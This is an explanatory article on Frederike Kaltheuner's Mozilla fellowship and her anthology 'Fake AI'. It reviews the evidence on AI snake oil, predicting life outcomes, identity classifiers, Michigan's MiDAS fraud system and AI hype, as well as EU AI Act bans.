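# Frederike Kaltheuner's Mozilla fellowship, the book Fake AI and her later work on AI policy

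## The Mozilla fellowship and the making of the book, 2018–2021

Frederike Kaltheuner is a German technology policy analyst and the editor of *Fake AI* (2021), a collection of seventeen short pieces about artificial intelligence products that do not, or cannot, do what their makers claim. A fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, funded much of the thinking behind the book. Before the fellowship, she worked at Privacy International, a London campaign group, where she led work on how companies track people. She has since directed a fund for European civil society groups, headed the technology and rights work at Human Rights Watch and advised on AI policy in Europe.

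"Artificial intelligence" is an umbrella term for a set of related technologies, and in 2021 most of what people sold under that name was machine learning. In machine learning, an algorithm finds statistical patterns in a large set of past examples and uses them to predict something about a new case, instead of following rules written by a programmer. An algorithm trained on enough photographs labelled "dog" will label new photographs, and one trained on the browsing histories of people who have stated their gender will guess a stranger's gender from the sites that stranger visits. The arithmetic is much the same in both cases, and the quality of the guess depends on whether the examples contain a pattern to find.

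Kaltheuner treats the looseness of the term "AI" as part of the problem. In her introduction, she grants that AI had by then matched or beaten people at narrowly defined tasks such as recognising objects. But a company selling software that scores job applicants can also call its product AI, and so benefit from the reputation of other people's research. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whose 2019 talk on "AI snake oil" had gone viral, told her that companies were using the label "AI" for systems that people would have called regression, or simply statistics, twenty years earlier. In his view, the difference is that statisticians ask whether such systems work.

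The book offers a more exact vocabulary. "AI snake oil" means commercial products sold without evidence that they work and with strong reason to think they cannot. "AI pseudoscience" means scientific claims built on unsound assumptions, for instance that criminality shows in a face. "Hype" is the exaggerated publicity around both. These distinctions are useful, but "fake AI" is itself a broad term. Kaltheuner applies it both to tools that cannot do what their makers claim and to tools that should not do it, and these two criticisms require different evidence.

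### The Quantcast file

Kaltheuner studied philosophy and politics at Maastricht and internet science at Oxford. When she spoke at the Austrian festival Elevate as a policy officer at Privacy International, the organisers listed earlier jobs as a technology reporter and as a data analyst at an online newspaper. By 2018 she was running Privacy International's programme on data exploitation. That year she asked the advertising company Quantcast for a copy of all the data it held on her, which European data protection law gives people a right to receive. She described the results in Privacy International's *I asked an online tracking company for all of my data*.

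Few people have heard of Quantcast, because it has no direct dealings with the people it tracks. It is a "third party" whose code is embedded in other websites, and it uses identifiers stored in a visitor's browser to link their visits to different sites. Quantcast claimed to collect audience data across more than 100 million websites. Its data on Kaltheuner for a single week filled over 5,300 rows and more than 46 columns, with time stamps, IP addresses, browser details and full web addresses. The full addresses identified the articles she had read, from which anyone could work out what she was investigating at Privacy International at the time. In the book she adds that the file also showed which restaurants she had booked and which words she had translated into German.

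Quantcast had also predicted her gender, age, education, household income and the number and ages of any children in her home. It had placed her in consumer categories whose names suggested they came from outside suppliers, including the data broker Acxiom, the credit reference agency Experian and MasterCard. MasterCard's category for frequent spending in bagel restaurants had some basis, since she remembered one night out with quite a few bagels. Acxiom classed her as a heavy spender on alcohol at home, possibly because she had once shopped for a birthday party. She could think of no reason for Experian's label, "World-Class Wealth". Another firm had wrongly matched her with buyers of baby nappies.

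One person's file is much better evidence of how much Quantcast collected, and of how little that person can find out about its reasoning, than of how often the company guesses right. Kaltheuner could not reconstruct which data had put her in any of these categories, or learn whether anyone was using them against her. She writes in *Fake AI* that she had expected to feel violated, but not so misunderstood. She also notes that ethnicity scoring was unlawful in the European Union, and that her file would have included an ethnicity score if she had made the request elsewhere.

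Quantcast argued that Kaltheuner had consented because at some point she must have clicked "I ACCEPT". But Quantcast also sold websites the pop-up window used to collect consent, and it boasted of a 90 per cent consent rate. To see what she was agreeing to, Kaltheuner had to find a very small link and then open a further list of hundreds of companies. One of them, Criteo, would have gained permission to match her online data with offline sources and to link her devices to one another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific and unambiguous, and a window built to make refusal tedious seems unlikely to meet that standard.

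Kaltheuner used a case that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had uncovered to show that marketing categories matter beyond advertising. Durham Police, in the north of England, were feeding Mosaic, Experian's marketing classification of households, into a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. The rating helped officers decide whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, so a wrong category could harm a suspect much more than an advertiser.

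Privacy International filed complaints against seven companies with the data protection authorities of France, Ireland and the UK: the data brokers Acxiom and Oracle, the advertising technology firms Criteo, Quantcast and Tapad, and the credit reference agencies Equifax and Experian. The group focused on profiling, arguing that the companies had no legal basis for using people's data as they did and breached GDPR principles including transparency, fairness and accuracy.

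The AI Now Institute, where Kaltheuner later worked, says her team's technical investigations of online advertising prompted statutory inquiries by regulators and pushed some of the world's most downloaded apps to change their practices. This claim comes from an employer's profile rather than an independent assessment, and the profile does not name the regulators or the apps. A statutory inquiry only begins a formal investigation and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

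### Mozilla's fellowship

Mozilla had set up its Tech Policy Fellowship in June 2017. Experts on internet policy were leaving government as administrations changed, and Mozilla wanted to keep them working on the subject, according to its *Increasing Momentum Around Tech Policy* (2017). Seven of the first ten fellows had recently held posts in the US federal government. They included Gigi Sohn, who had advised the head of the Federal Communications Commission, and Terah Lyons, who had worked on machine intelligence at the White House. Each fellow was to spend a year working independently, in contact with Mozilla's policy staff.

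By the time Kaltheuner joined, the scheme had become one of three tracks in a broader programme. In its call for 2019–2020 fellows, Mozilla invited applications from open web activists, tech policy professionals and scientists, and showed particular interest in people working on "better machine decision making". This fitted the foundation's decision in 2019 to focus a significant part of its programmes on AI.

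The Mozilla Foundation placed ten activists with host organisations that year, including Daniel Leufer, who joined the digital rights group Access Now to tackle myths about AI, and Petra Molnar, who joined the network European Digital Rights to study the use of AI in migration. After School Africa, a site that lists scholarships, described policy fellows, by contrast, as independent researchers whom Mozilla would not necessarily match with any institution.

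The fellowships paid well by the standards of civil society. The Mozilla Foundation reported that fellowships ending in 2019 paid from $30,000 to more than $150,000, with an average of $117,000, including supplements. For the 2019–2020 intake, the listings site Opportunities for Africans reported a stipend of $60,000 for researchers and activists. It noted that funding depended on the track, so a policy fellow may have received a different amount.

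Sources differ slightly on the dates of Kaltheuner's fellowship. Mozilla's call set the term at ten months, from October 2019 to July 2020. The German media art organisation Werkleitz dates her fellowship to 2019–2020, while the conference re:publica gives "2019-2019", which must be an error. A newsletter from the Mozilla Foundation (2020) still listed her as a fellow in October 2020, though it marked several other people as former fellows. It also listed Leufer and others from her intake as fellows, so either Mozilla kept them on past July or the newsletter mentioned them as fellows after their terms had ended. By the issue for January and February 2021, the Mozilla Foundation (2021) had moved her to the alumni. A fellowship that began in October 2019 and ended in the second half of 2020 fits all of these sources except re:publica.

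According to Mozilla Festival's *Trustworthy Technology in the Time of a Pandemic*, her project was to examine AI systems that classify and judge people's identities and emotions, and to find out where and how organisations were using them. Because of the pandemic, she also took public questions for the festival on contact tracing and on whether face masks defeat facial recognition. In June 2020 she wrote an article for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation of the German Green party, on Britain as an example of how not to use technology in a pandemic.

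Kaltheuner also kept working on advertising. With Harriet Kingaby, a fellow placed at Consumers International, she published the policy brief *Ad Break for Europe*. The European Commission was then preparing separate measures on platforms, AI, privacy and competition, each of which affected some part of online advertising. Kingaby and Kaltheuner feared that the rules would be incoherent or miss the main harm, because none of the measures dealt with advertising as the business model that pays for most of the web. They wanted Europe to invest early in other ways of funding online content, and they warned against settling for "a tamed version of surveillance capitalism", meaning an economy that still runs on people's data but with more restraint.

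The fellowship writing that matters most for the book is a short essay, "Acknowledging the Limits of Our AI (and Our DNA)". It dates from March 2020, since it mentions the resignation "last month" of Andrew Sabisky, a British government adviser who had linked race with intelligence. Kaltheuner begins with some of the odder products of commercial genetic testing. A German start-up claimed to make muesli to suit a customer's DNA, and the flat-sharing site SpareRoom had tried out genetically matched roommates. At first she thought these were a clever way of getting people to hand over their genetic data, since people can find out whether they get on with a roommate by meeting for coffee. She came to worry more about the idea being sold along with the test, that biology determines who a person is.

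Kaltheuner bases her scientific argument on the work of the geneticist Kevin Mitchell. Genes set the rules for how a body and brain develop, but development also involves molecular randomness, so the same genes can lead to noticeably different results. She concludes that nobody will ever accurately predict intelligence from a genome, however good the genetics becomes. Randomness limits the accuracy of such predictions without making them worthless, and Kaltheuner accepts that researchers have found genetic variants associated with intelligence. Her argument is still strong enough to use against the companies, because they were promising individual customers something far more definite than a weak statistical association.

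She then turns to AI and a Stanford study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. She sees in it the same belief that something fixed and inborn makes people what they are, and that a machine can detect it from the body. Critics had called the study phrenology, after the nineteenth-century practice of judging character from the shape of the head, but journalists kept repeating its conclusion as fact.

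### From fellowship to book

Kaltheuner's own chapter in the book, "Who am I as data?", opens with the Quantcast file and later reuses passages from the DNA essay almost word for word, including the mention of muesli. The other sixteen pieces took longer than the fellowship. She interviewed Narayanan over Zoom in January 2021, while in lockdown in Berlin, and one of the chapters cites a magazine article from that March. By the time the book came out, she was director of the European AI Fund, a philanthropic initiative to strengthen civil society. In her acknowledgements, she describes a period of "collective late-stage pandemic burnout" and thanks Mozilla for trusting a "nonlinear process" and for giving her time and space to think. The project had started as a survey of where companies and governments use identity-reading software and became an anthology about why so much AI does not work.

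Meatspace Press, a small publisher of books on technology and society, released *Fake AI* in 2021 as a 206-page paperback and a free PDF. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit it and share the result on the same terms.

The 23 contributors, including Kaltheuner, came from varied backgrounds. Narayanan was an associate professor of computer science and Abeba Birhane a doctoral candidate in cognitive science. Five AI researchers, among them Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, wrote together about the datasets used to test AI systems. The journalist James Vincent wrote about a publicist's pitch for an AI toothbrush, and the artist Adam Harvey about what counts as a face to a computer. Andrew Strait, who had moderated content for Google in the mid-2010s, wrote about automating that job, and Favour Borokini and Ridwan Oloyede wrote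 about financial technology in Nigeria. Some contributors came through Mozilla, including the fellows Deborah Raji, who audits algorithms, and Fieke Jansen, who wrote with Corinne Cath about the public lists that cities keep of their algorithms. Most of the contributors were already critics of the AI industry, and Kaltheuner's introduction, titled "This book is an intervention", does not present the book as a debate.

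The book's design is a joke about its subject. The designers, Carlos Romo-Melgar, John Philip Sage and Roxy Zeiher, generated page layouts with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one machine learning model generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real examples, while the first is trained to produce images that the second classifies as real. The designers trained theirs on scans of existing books, but they had only 200 images, and the model "overfitted", which means that its output was too close to the examples to include much that was new. They picked the results they liked and fitted the text to the shapes, so some columns lean or narrow for no apparent reason. They used a second GAN, trained on the logos of AI companies and of organisations in Anguilla (the Caribbean territory that owns the ".ai" web suffix), to generate strange lettering for every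 "AI" in the text, which they inserted with an ordinary search-and-replace rule. The designers write in their closing notes that one could call *Fake AI* the first book designed by an AI, and then explain how much of the work people did.

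## AI that claims to predict lives or detect identity

Arvind Narayanan supplied most of the book's working definitions, and when Kaltheuner interviewed him he added another category to snake oil and pseudoscience. He called it "misguided research", and his example was election forecasting. The political scientists who do this work are rigorous and know their statistics, but in his view they have stopped asking whom the forecasts help. (He admitted to refreshing the *New York Times* forecast himself, because uncertainty is so uncomfortable.)

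He also thinks people confuse three objections to AI products: that a system is biased, that it is inaccurate, and that nobody should use it for its intended purpose. His 2019 talk dealt only with accuracy, which he thinks hardly matters for some products. For example, software that guesses gender from faces is used commercially in cameras in the back of taxis to pick advertisements for passengers. Better training data could make such a camera fairer and more accurate, but there would still be no good reason to install it.

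Narayanan's talk was prompted by hiring software that scored job applicants on video interviews, partly by how they talked. He suspects that some of these tools are elaborate random-number generators, though he thinks even a random-number generator might improve on what employers do now. Beyond basic tests of preparation and competence, he says, nobody can predict who will do well in a job, so hiring is already close to a biased lottery. An employer with a thousand applications for two posts wants a ranking, and the vendor offers one cheaply, with statistics showing that it reduces some kinds of bias. Showing that the people the tool picks do better than the people it rejects is much harder, because the employer never sees the rejected applicants at work. Narayanan thinks buyers either accept this or prefer not to know.

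That explains why people buy these tools, but he calls it an educated guess and cites no trial of a hiring tool. An employer who believed him could give every applicant a basic competence test and choose at random among those who pass, without paying a licence fee.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Narayanan's favourite evidence came from a contest to predict how children's lives turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which Narayanan co-authored, reported the results. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017, outsiders had not yet seen the age-15 data. The organisers gave each team 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth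 to age 9, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The teams had to predict the outcomes for the other half.

There were six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (roughly, perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by

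R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²,

where the average is that of the families whose outcomes the teams could see. A score of 0 is what a team would get by predicting this average for everyone, and a score of 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. In terms of the typical size of an error, 0.2 is an improvement of about 11 per cent on guessing the average, and 0.05 an improvement of less than 3 per cent.

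Salganik and colleagues compared these entries with a regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a closely related one, at age nine. The regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

Narayanan told Kaltheuner that no team's predictions were "significantly better than random prediction". This overstates the result, because a score of 0.2, though low, is clearly above zero, and even zero represents a sensible guess rather than a random one. The contest did support his claim in the same answer that nobody can do much better than a simple regression with a few variables.

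A prediction can also be useful despite a low R² when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, gives the rates in the contest's training data as 21 per cent for layoffs, 23 per cent for job training and 6 per cent for evictions, and warns that such differences make the scores hard to compare. For illustration, a hypothetical model might correctly identify a tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 18 per cent, three times the average, but not otherwise distinguish between families. Its R² would be only about 0.03. A charity with money to help one family in ten would still find the model useful, but a landlord who used it to turn families away would be wrong about 82 per cent of those he rejected.

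The contest therefore gives good reason to doubt that complex models predict much better than simple ones, but it is weaker evidence that prediction is useless. It also didn't test any hiring tools. Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability may differ for other outcomes, other data and predictions over shorter periods.

### Luck, missing data and later contests

Sara McLanahan, who co-organised the contest, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades the winning model had predicted badly.

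A model's expected squared error has two parts. One is the variation among people who look identical in the data, which no algorithm can remove without new information. The other is the model's error in estimating the average for each such group. Bella, whose parents were married and steadily employed, did badly because her father died after the last survey used for the predictions and her mother became depressed. Charles reported grades of 1.75 on a four-point scale, against a prediction of 3.15, because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

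No survey at age nine could have recorded either event. The interviewers found things a survey might have asked about, such as an elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning, but no short list of questions that would have improved the predictions for most children. Adding thousands more questions creates another problem, because the number of possible combinations of answers grows much faster than the number of families. Forty life stories, explained afterwards, cannot show how much of the prediction error is luck, but they make it hard to believe that a better algorithm would remove most of that error.

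*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the exercise from six outcomes to 484, using the same survey and up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. But some outcomes were fairly predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other and 0.53 for household income. Since marriage and income are social outcomes, this counts against Kaltheuner's statement in her introduction that using AI to predict "any social outcome" is fundamentally dubious.

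Even so, machine learning added little predictive accuracy. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on a single variable, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was only 0.06. But they used ordinary models and left out newer methods, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data.

A Dutch contest did include newer methods and far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were known, and a smaller group used government records on about six million people. The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a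 model finds most of the people who have a child and rarely flags anyone else. The best score was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the records. Of the people the best records-based model predicted would have a child, 55 per cent did.

Entrants using the records also tried a fine-tuned large language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind such models) trained on people's life histories. Both scored 0.57, slightly below an established method that combines many decision trees. Language models have improved a lot since the teams submitted their entries in 2024, but a better model still cannot use information missing from the data. The most useful information in the survey was whether people intended to have a child, and when. A regression using only those intentions scored 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the survey models beat it.

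Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well births could be predicted if the only obstacles were chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. For the survey, the highest possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The best model scored well below that, so these chance events cannot account for all of its errors. Narayanan had said that a great deal of success in life is "just randomness". Part of what looks random about births may depend on information that researchers do not yet have.

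### From weak predictions to illegitimate decisions

Narayanan's own criticism went beyond accuracy. He and three colleagues coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the definition with college admissions. A model that admits applicants based on their predicted first-year grades counts as predictive optimization, but a fixed rule about test scores or a model that imitates past admissions officers does not.

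Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight systems as case studies and raised seven objections. One is limited accuracy. Another is that even a good prediction may not show what to do. A model can correctly predict that a defendant is likely to miss a court date without showing that jail is a better response than, say, a reminder. Developers also tend to predict what they can measure, such as arrests, instead of what they care about, such as crime. People also change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards. In the researchers' hypothetical example, an American state issues driving licences based on predicted accident risk, and families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores.

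They conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. This standard is demanding, and human judges and managers would often fail it too. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could cut pre-trial detention by 40 per cent with no increase in crime. If that is roughly right, a model with mediocre predictions can still make better decisions than the person it replaces. The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is strongest in areas such as hiring, where nobody has compared the model's decisions with those people make.

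Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor brought the argument to a wider audience in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They separate predictive AI, which they think mostly fails to do what its sellers promise, from generative AI, which produces text and images and which they consider useful but flawed. The distinction has become more important as generative systems have improved, because a model's ability to prove a theorem is not evidence that it can predict which nine-year-old will later lose a parent.

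### Birhane's "Cheap AI"

Abeba Birhane's chapter in Kaltheuner's book is about who is harmed when such systems fail. She starts from "cheap talk", which has no consequences for the speaker but harms people at the margins, and uses "cheap AI" to mean AI applied to a problem it cannot solve. Its makers risk at most some embarrassment, while the people it is used on may lose their liberty. She argues that cheap AI rests on the assumption that trustworthiness, emotion or sexual preference is a fixed trait that shows in the face or body. She traces this thinking back to race science and to Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, the German doctor who divided humanity into five varieties in 1795.

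Birhane's most unusual claim is that withholding judgement on a lie detector or a "criminal face" classifier until someone has measured how well it works already concedes too much. She thinks this gives a bigoted assumption the standing of a scientific hypothesis and treats its promoters and critics as two sides of equal merit. Meanwhile, the products spread because making them is quick and well funded, while the people who debunk them often have precarious jobs.

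This argument goes too far if it rules out testing. Birhane herself argues against race science with the finding that people differ more within racial groups than between them, which had to be measured. But she is persuasive about who should carry the risk while the evidence is missing. A company that wants to judge honesty from the way people walk has no right to use travellers at a border to test whether it can.

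Her examples also cover a wider range of technology than her definition does. She includes most public uses of facial recognition, and mentions three Black men whom police had wrongly detained because of it. Software can match a face to a photograph of the same person, though sometimes badly and with unequal error rates, whereas reading criminality from a face has no comparable basis. In Narayanan's terms, the wrongful detentions call for objections about bias, accuracy and use, which apply whether or not the technology is pseudoscience.

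### "Who am I as data?"

Kaltheuner's chapter discusses identity prediction, which means inferring someone's gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation from data or images. After her experience with Quantcast, she distinguishes two ways companies and governments do this.

Kaltheuner calls online advertisers' approach pragmatic. When an advertising system labels her a woman, it is predicting that she will click and buy like other people with that label. Following the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold, she treats the label as arbitrary. The advertiser keeps it if it brings in clicks or sales, whether or not it is true.

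The essentialist approach presents the label as a fact about the person. Kaltheuner's examples are cameras meant to spot Uyghurs in a crowd, accent recognition used by immigration authorities to determine nationality, and the Stanford study of sexual orientation and faces. Nationality is her clearest case, because it is a legal status that people can change without changing their accent.

Kaltheuner argues that identity cannot be detected the way an object's colour or shape can. She draws on the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's idea that no deep similarity unites everyone who shares an identity, even though identities matter greatly to them. People continually negotiate their identities with others, and the categories themselves change. Designers must settle on one version of those categories before they can train a system, and the results leave out anyone who doesn't fit. She concludes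 that AI cannot detect gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation, that every attempt to do so is pseudoscience, and that more or better data would not help.

The conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. If "detect" means guessing a label more often than chance would, advertisers do it every day, and Kaltheuner describes some of Quantcast's inferences as "eerily accurate". If it means having the authority to settle what someone is, she is right, and no level of accuracy would prove her wrong. Most of the chapter supports this second reading, though the word "impossible" suggests the first.

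### The Stanford study

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published the study as *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), after a preprint the year before. They took photographs of white Americans from a dating site, used an existing face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers, and trained a simple regression on the numbers. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for human judges. With five photographs of each man, the model's accuracy rose to 91 per cent.

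Choosing between two men, when exactly one of them is gay, is much easier than finding gay men in a crowd. Suppose 50 people in a population of 1,000 belong to some group, and a classifier is right about 80 per cent of members and 80 per cent of non-members. It would correctly flag 40 members, miss 10 and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950 people, so only 17 per cent of the 230 people flagged would be members. A program that labelled everybody a non-member would be right 95 per cent of the time, which is why Narayanan told Kaltheuner that a headline accuracy figure is almost never meaningful by itself. A person flagged by the classifier is still more than three times as likely as average to belong to the group, so a police force willing to harass the 190 non-members might find it good enough.

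Wang and Kosinski defended their work as a warning to gay people that governments and companies could already do this. Narayanan accepts that reasoning in computer security, where finding a flaw is hard and fixing it is easy. But people can't change their faces to protect themselves, and he thinks a peer-reviewed paper mainly gives a repressive government something to cite. Kaltheuner objects that the study included only white people and sorted everyone as male or female and gay or straight.

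Researchers disagreed about what the model had picked up. Wang and Kosinski pointed to a theory that hormones before birth affect both facial shape and sexual orientation, though they acknowledged a role for grooming. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018) that make-up, glasses, facial hair and the angle of a selfie could explain much of the result. John Leuner repeated the study with new dating-site photographs in *A Replication Study* (2019), and his neural network reached 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women. Changing a person's make-up, glasses or facial hair did not mislead his models, which counts against the critics' explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred pictures still reached 63 and 72 per cent, so a good part of the signal does not depend on the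 shape of the face.

These results refute the claim that AI cannot infer sexual orientation from photographs. They offer little support for the idea Kaltheuner was attacking, that orientation is inherent in a person's facial features, because dating photographs also reflect how people choose to present themselves to possible partners. Her case for banning such systems also does not depend on their being inaccurate, since an accurate classifier would be more dangerous to a gay man in a country that imprisons gay men.

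### Red lines

Kaltheuner welcomed Google's decision in 2020 to drop gender recognition from an image-analysis service it sold to developers, but she did not want to rely on companies' goodwill. She called for red lines, meaning legal bans on certain uses, because setting standards for how to use a system means accepting that it may be used.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. It would be illegal to sell European police or employers a product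 based on the Stanford study to identify gay people.

The list of traits does not include gender, so the Act does not ban the camera in the taxi. Emotion recognition remains legal in shops and at borders, subject to other rules, and the ban on biometric sorting has an exception for some police work. The Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research, so Wang and Kosinski could repeat their study. The ban on biometric sorting does not cover profiles built from browsing history, like the one Quantcast had of Kaltheuner, because they involve no biometric data. Employers may still buy software that ranks job applicants, but the Act classes it as high-risk and sets requirements for documentation, testing and human oversight.

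## Why faulty AI is built and sold, and what the contributors propose

In her introduction to *Fake AI*, Kaltheuner asks why there are so many useless and dangerous AI systems. The other contributors variously blame careless engineers, misleading tests, the rewards of exaggeration and a habit of automating decisions that people should make.

### Careless engineering in Michigan

Deborah Raji blames the people who build the systems. Her chapter begins with the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in August 1907 and killed 75 of the 86 workers on it. The official inquiry blamed two engineers by name. Her second example is the Chevrolet Corvair, an unstable car that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader made notorious in 1965. The manufacturer blamed dealers for not recommending the tyre pressures that would correct its steering. Raji argues that AI companies make similar excuses.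 Amazon, for instance, defended its face recognition by saying that police should set a higher accuracy threshold than the default.

Raji once worked on an applied machine learning team that would deploy a model at a client's request even after a live pilot had failed. No rule required the team to review its data, report failures or recall a faulty model.

Her most striking example is MiDAS, software that Michigan used to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit. She writes that it falsely accused over 20,000 people, had a 93 per cent error rate and stayed in use for at least three years. All three figures need correcting, and most of the evidence was already public when her chapter appeared.

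The 93 per cent figure comes from a partial review. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it re-examined. The computer had handled these cases alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state finished its review that August, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that it reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44 per cent of 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Those reversals total about 44,000, though some people had more than one case. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused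 at about 40,000.

So Raji's count was too low and her error rate somewhat too high. The disputed findings also cover less than two years, from October 2013 to August 2015, when the state stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

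The "error rate" is the share of fraud findings that the state reversed, not the share of all claims that the software got wrong. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so the software was often right that there was an overpayment but wrong to treat it as fraud.

In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS judged intent very crudely. It looked for discrepancies in a claimant's records, sent out a questionnaire and applied fixed rules to the result. According to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants were found to have committed fraud if, for example, they failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. MiDAS then began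 collecting the money, including by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

MiDAS seems to have followed its rules, so it illustrates Raji's point about responsibility much better than it illustrates AI that doesn't work. Somebody had to decide that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. Adding people was not enough to fix it, since the state reversed 44 per cent of the investigated findings. Carr describes an agency short of money, which owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years. Some of the people it accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

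Raji, Kumar and colleagues developed the chapter into a general argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They think critics and regulators, as well as sellers, tend to assume AI products work, and so debate whether a product is fair or explainable before anyone has checked that it does anything useful. They took 283 incidents from a public database and sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear only after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Because they selected only failures, their collection is good evidence of how AI products fail but not of how often.

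Their most practical suggestion is to use consumer law. Proving that an algorithm discriminates can be legally difficult, but the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without showing that the seller meant to deceive. People injured by defective software have a harder time, since as of 2022 no such case had led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Consumer law would probably have done little for the claimants in Michigan, because the state was the customer and the agency had wanted the software to make as many decisions as possible.

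### What a good test score means

Engineers who do test their systems may test the wrong thing. Razvan Amironesei, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna, Hilary Nicole and Andrew Smart write about benchmark datasets, the standard collections of labelled examples that researchers use to test and compare AI systems. They discuss ImageNet, which has more than 14 million hand-labelled images. Research led by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen had found insults among the labels, such as "slattern" for a woman in a bikini and "alcoholic" for a man drinking a beer.

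Amironesei and his co-authors argue that researchers treat such labels as facts and high scores as progress in AI generally, although nobody has fully explained what the scores measure. They want researchers to document who made a dataset, why and on what assumptions, and how others later used it or objected to it.

The insults are a real fault, but they are weak evidence that the scores are misleading, because the competition that made ImageNet famous used 1,000 categories, nearly all of them animals and objects. Raji and colleagues cite a more relevant finding, that models developed on ImageNet perform poorly under real changes in lighting or pose. Narayanan told Kaltheuner about a similar problem in medicine. Developers train a model on some of one hospital's records and test it on the rest, but its accuracy drops sharply at a hospital with different patients. Better documentation might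 warn a buyer about this, but a trial in the buyer's own hospital would show how accurate the model is there.

### Why hype persists

Gemma Milne, a science and technology writer, defines hype as exaggerated publicity that captures attention and inflates expectations. She thinks it is not always a lie and that it persists because it is useful. Start-ups need investors, charities need donors and researchers need grants, and all compete for the attention of busy people. Hype helps both good ideas and snake oil get from the laboratory to the market.

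Milne wants audiences to be more critical, people in the industry to admit their own part in hype, and companies to make "more boring AI". Her own explanation suggests this will not be enough, because a start-up that describes its product modestly will lose investors to a rival that exaggerates. Enforcing consumer law against misleading claims, as Raji and colleagues suggest, would restrain the rival as well.

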